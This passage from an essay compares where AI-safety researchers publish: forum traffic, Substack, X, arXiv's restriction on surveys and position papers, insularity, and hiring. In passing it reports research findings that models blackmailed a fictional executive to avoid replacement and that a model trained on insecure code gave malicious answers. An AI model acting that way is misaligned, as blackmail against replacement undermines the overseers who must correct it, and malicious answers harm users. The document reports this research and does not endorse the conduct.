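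The fall stopped in late 2024. Cheng's *EA Forum update (June 2025)* described usage as stable, and Cheng later reported that the decline did not resume in 2025, even though the team cut its staff time on the forum by more than half. A commenter on the June update divided the forum's staff costs by its roughly 240 hours of use a day and got $6.17 per hour of use. The commenter doubted that users would pay that much and concluded that the team should spend less time on the forum. Another user replied that what mattered was how much the forum increased the good its readers did, and estimated that each hour of their own use was worth $400 or more. That estimate rests on several guesses, including one about the value of the user's whole career.

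LessWrong reported 4.2 million users and 22 million page views for 2025. The number of users almost doubled from the year before, while visits and page views grew by around 65%, so the average user viewed fewer pages, about five over the whole year. Many people presumably followed one link and never came back. Hundreds to thousands of people a day were reaching the site through language models. Submissions more than tripled, but many broke the rules on AI text. According to one commenter, most of the traffic goes to posts more than a year old. Someone publishing a first post may therefore gain very little from the extra visitors.

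Outside estimates suggest that LessWrong's traffic held up in early 2026. Similarweb (2026) ranked it 38,129th among the world's websites in January and 33,916th in April. Visitors viewed about three pages per visit in both months, though the average visit shortened from 3 minutes 47 seconds to 3 minutes 20 seconds.

The two forums' totals aren't comparable, because the EA Forum's covers users in a single month and LessWrong's covers everyone Google Analytics recorded in a year. Their trends are easier to compare. Lightcone's 2024 fundraising post, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, said that FTX's collapse had probably reduced LessWrong's traffic too, but much less than the EA Forum's.

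### Why writers stay or leave

Cheng left the EA Forum in 2026 and wrote that drama drove the most engagement there and caused the worst comment sections. So an author can get attention fastest by joining a fight, where careful reasoning is hardest to notice. Technical improvements made little difference to engagement, even ones that had seemed certain to help, such as adjusting how fast posts left the front page based on how often each user visited. Cheng had come to prefer a smaller, healthier forum to a larger one that resembled the rest of the internet.

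The staff also worried about losing good writers. In *Three lower-cost options for running the EA Forum* (2025), Cheng warned that strong authors might go to Substack if the forum became a much worse place to publish. One commenter doubted that the software mattered much, because writers who wanted money would go to Substack anyway and writers who wanted to talk to effective altruists would stay. Forum users can't take their karma elsewhere, but another commenter pointed out that Substack authors own their mailing lists and so can keep their readers if they leave.

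A third commenter thought a forum's most important job was to let isolated people find others like themselves, get feedback and become researchers. Over 20 years, a series of mailing lists and websites, including LessWrong and the EA Forum, had done this. The commenter could imagine Substack and Twitter together taking over that role, but thought people might prefer something else within a few years.

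LessWrong users have also complained of a decline, despite the traffic. In *No comment*, DirectedEvolution (2026) listed possible causes, including competition from Substack and AI chat, and an influx of people interested in AI but not in rationality. DirectedEvolution thought the site had lost engaged readers more than it had lost writing. In this account, top authors seemed to comment on one another's posts much more often in the early years, and amateurs keep writing because they feel part of a running conversation. DirectedEvolution found money a poor substitute for that engagement. Readers who had liked the free posts paid for new ones and were often disappointed, which helped end that period of DirectedEvolution's writing.

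Another LessWrong user suggested comparing any such theory with the simplest explanation, which is that few people anywhere keep a blog going for ten years. Most of today's popular Twitter accounts probably weren't big ten years ago either.

Lightcone has had some success in getting people to write. In November 2025, 41 writers paid to stay at its Berkeley campus for Inkhaven, a programme in which they published a post every day. They wrote 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month. Their posts averaged 50 karma, compared with 27.8 for everyone else's, and 11 of them were among the month's top 20. A post from the programme was about three times as likely as other posts to reach the top 20. The participants were already keen writers, and living together may have led them to read and upvote one another, so the figures don't measure how much the programme improved anybody's work.

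LessWrong also still has prestige. In *What's Wrong With LessWrong?*, Hashem (2026) described posting an essay first on another discussion board, where people pushed back better and writing that looked unimpressive wouldn't be hidden. Hashem also posted it on LessWrong because the site had "a certain cachet" and "Important People read it".

### What each channel rewards

The other channels differ from the forums in who lets a piece through and in what a stranger can count afterwards.

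| Channel | Who filters | Visible measure | Main readers | What does well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, EA Forum | Moderators, then voters | Karma, comments | People in or near the field | Arguments that hold up under replies |
| X | Followers and a ranking algorithm | Likes, reposts, views | AI researchers, company staff, journalists | A striking result in a few lines |
| Substack | The author, then subscribers | Likes, sometimes subscriber numbers | People who chose that author | Regular writing in a recognisable voice |
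| arXiv | Moderators, without full peer review | No score, though other sites count citations | Machine-learning researchers | Experiments and formal results |
| Podcasts | The host | Views, subscribers | Listeners from inside and outside the field | Clear explanation without a script |
| Company research blogs | Managers, lawyers and press staff | Usually none | Other researchers, journalists, officials | Work that needs the company's models or money |
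| Stand-alone sites | The project's own team | Usually none, apart from press coverage | The public, journalists, officials | Large, well-designed projects |

X suits results that people can grasp at once. In February 2025 Owain Evans, who leads a group studying how language models generalise, used it to announce a finding called emergent misalignment. The team had trained a model to write insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. One screenshot was enough to show why this mattered. Adam Gleave, the former LTFF manager who founded FAR.AI, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter beforehand. He suggested that researchers have less reason to publish at a conference if their standing depends mostly on "how many Twitter likes you get". A careful study that found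 nothing, or an argument that takes ten minutes to set up, will probably do worse on X than on a forum. The experiment with economists' job-market papers suggests that who shares a thread matters more than how many people see it.

Writers on Substack can publish without anyone's approval, but an unknown writer starts with no subscribers. On LessWrong, moderators put an approved first post in front of strangers the same day. A newsletter therefore suits people who already have some reputation and want to keep it independent of any forum. Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of Conjecture, already had an audience before publishing an essay criticising the AI safety community in a personal newsletter in February 2026.

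Substack may also be past its fastest growth. Johnson (2026), in *Why everyone in media is freaking out about Substack*, summarised recent reports of slower subscriber growth, fewer readers opening newsletters, and discontent among some writers. Authors who own their mailing lists could at least move again.

Podcast guests mostly need a reputation before they are invited. Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander discussed their team's *AI 2027* scenario on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2025. Kokotajlo was already known for refusing OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, and Alexander for his blog. An hours-long interview is good evidence that a guest understands a subject, because the guest can't consult a language model mid-conversation. But a host chooses only a few dozen guests a year, so newcomers can rarely provide this evidence.

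A company research blog is even harder to get onto without a job or a collaborator at the company. In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment* on its own site. *Agentic Misalignment* reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Such a study can reach journalists and officials because of the company's name, and readers may remember the company better than the researchers.

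The company also decides what appears, so an employer reading a company blog sees only work that passed internal review. A former OpenAI employee described the company's review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who looked for unflattering implications in papers and blog posts. The employee said that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances rather than quality, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher there said claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

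*AI 2027* shows how far a stand-alone site can reach. Its website had about 5 million users in 2025, more than LessWrong had, but only 10 million page views, or two per user. By December, people had viewed the scenario more than 9 million times, and the two most popular videos about it had about 13 million views together. Lightcone, which designed the site, gave itself around 30% of the credit for the scenario's impact and the writers the rest. This is only its own guess, but other groups did then ask it for similar websites. A newcomer working alone, with a good idea but no designer, can't easily do the same.

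### What arXiv stopped accepting

arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers before, or instead of, publishing them in a journal. Moderators check that a paper belongs there, but they don't review it in detail. It gives an unknown author a document that academics will recognise as a paper, which a forum post often isn't.

On 31 October 2025 arXiv announced a restriction in its computer science section. Anyone submitting a review article, which surveys existing research, or a position paper, which argues for an opinion, must now show that a journal or conference has accepted it after peer review. Review at a conference workshop generally doesn't count. arXiv explained that language models had made such papers quick to produce, and that moderators could no longer cope with the number arriving. The restriction doesn't affect papers that report new research.

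The restriction covers the kinds of writing that newcomers to AI safety often start with. A student with a long review of interpretability research, like the one who struggled to get theirs onto the Alignment Forum, would now have to get it accepted by a journal or conference before posting it in arXiv's computer science section. The restriction also applies to well-known authors. In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere posted *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper urging developers to preserve people's ability to read a model's written reasoning. Under the new practice, they would have had to get it accepted at a reviewed venue first or publish it elsewhere, though they were prominent enough to find readers easily on X or a company blog.

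So for essays and surveys the restriction makes the forums more useful. For experiments, arXiv remains open and probably carries more weight with academics.

### Is forum publishing too insular?

Transformer argues that AI safety has built its own system for training, funding and publishing researchers, and that its ideas don't get enough scrutiny as a result. Some academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the main academic venues and rediscover existing methods. Another group of researchers compared studies of AI scheming to ape language research from 50 years ago, when people who wanted apes to talk read too much into the animals' behavior. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has written that LessWrong's more confident claims lead some established academics to dismiss its users as unaware of how little they know.

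The insularity also affects hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for a new team, said it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. Public writing is supposed to solve this problem, but posting on a forum solves it only with readers who go there.

Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which is part of the network the article criticizes, so hostility to the field is an unlikely motive. The article also credits LessWrong and the Alignment Forum with quick, detailed and good-faith discussions that are rare in traditional venues.

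The usual defence of these channels is that peer review takes too long. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". The emergent misalignment result supports his point, since *Nature* published it in January 2026, almost 11 months after Evans announced it on X. By then other teams had spent most of a year building on it. Review in computer science has other problems too, and the ICML conference has had to condemn reviewers who have ChatGPT do their reviews.

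But the same case shows that a team can publish quickly and still submit the work for review, so the need for speed is a good reason to publish before journal review but not to skip it. Krueger reported in 2023 that researchers outside universities gave three main reasons for avoiding machine-learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. The first reason is close to the critics' complaint.

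A job seeker's strong LessWrong post may satisfy a hiring manager at an alignment nonprofit, but a university department or government laboratory may want a paper. The new Alignment Journal could give theoretical researchers evidence that both kinds of employer would accept. If arXiv recognises the journal's reviews, these researchers' position papers could also become eligible for arXiv again.

### The same work in several places

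Authors can usually use more than one of these channels. A list of high-scoring LessWrong posts from 2026 includes Alfour's newsletter essay, with 232 points and 28 comments, and a newsletter post by the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, with 252 points and 41 comments. Evans and colleagues posted their work on emergent misalignment on X, LessWrong and arXiv. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used the Alignment Forum to announce in late 2025 that it was moving away from some of its earlier work.

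The EA Forum has a built-in option for cross-posting, which publishes the same post on LessWrong, although in August 2026 a commenter on Etherington's post about the new code found that the option had stopped working. Staff also promote forum posts on X, Reddit and Instagram, and send the forum's weekly digest through Substack. Readers also come to the forums from Substack. *Open Thread 413* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's Substack, included an appeal to the blog's many readers to support the fundraiser for LessWrong's parent organisation.

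Someone who counts Substack posts about AI safety could therefore mistake an added outlet for a migration. The more important change may be where authors publish first and where they answer questions. Each copy of a post has its own comments and score, so a grantmaker who looks only at LessWrong could see 40 points and miss a long, impressive exchange under the original.

Cross-posting also doesn't guarantee attention. *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* (ykevinzhang, 2026), an essay reposted from Substack, had only 3 points soon after it appeared on LessWrong. It was about Reddit's business rather than AI safety, and forum readers have little reason to upvote a piece written for a different audience.

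### Attention without a job offer

Lightcone wrote in its 2024 fundraising post that traffic was a useful "sign of life" but nowhere near enough to establish a large positive impact. Traffic is even weaker evidence about careers, because very few of the people counted award grants or hire anyone.

Suppose that 40 people make most of the decisions about junior alignment jobs, and that a forum post reaches 20 of them among its 800 readers, while a thread on X reaches five among its 80,000. The thread has 100 times the audience, but the post reaches four times as many of the people who could hire its author. Nobody publishes figures on how many of these people a piece of writing reaches. Such figures would matter more each year, since applications to MATS have grown about twentyfold in three years and the people choosing among them have no more time than before.

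Some users do report that posting led to a job. In an EA Forum survey that Cheng described, one respondent had shared a post, heard from a reader who encouraged them to apply for a role, and received an offer. This took only one reader, and Apollo's founder heard from employers in the same way. The survey can't show how often this happens, because people whose posts led to nothing had less to report.

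Ideas can also spread much further than their authors' names. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, was struck that an AI institute in Beijing sorted risks much as a LessWrong or EA Forum post would. He didn't know how much of the resemblance came from the forums, but even if all of it did, no particular author would have become better known in Beijing.

Traffic may become an even worse measure. ykevinzhang reports that Google is sending fewer people to Reddit because its AI-written answers give searchers what they wanted without a click. LessWrong has so far gained visitors from language models, but the same could happen there. A post's argument might then reach more people through chatbots while its page views fell, and a grantmaker who read it there might never learn who wrote the post.
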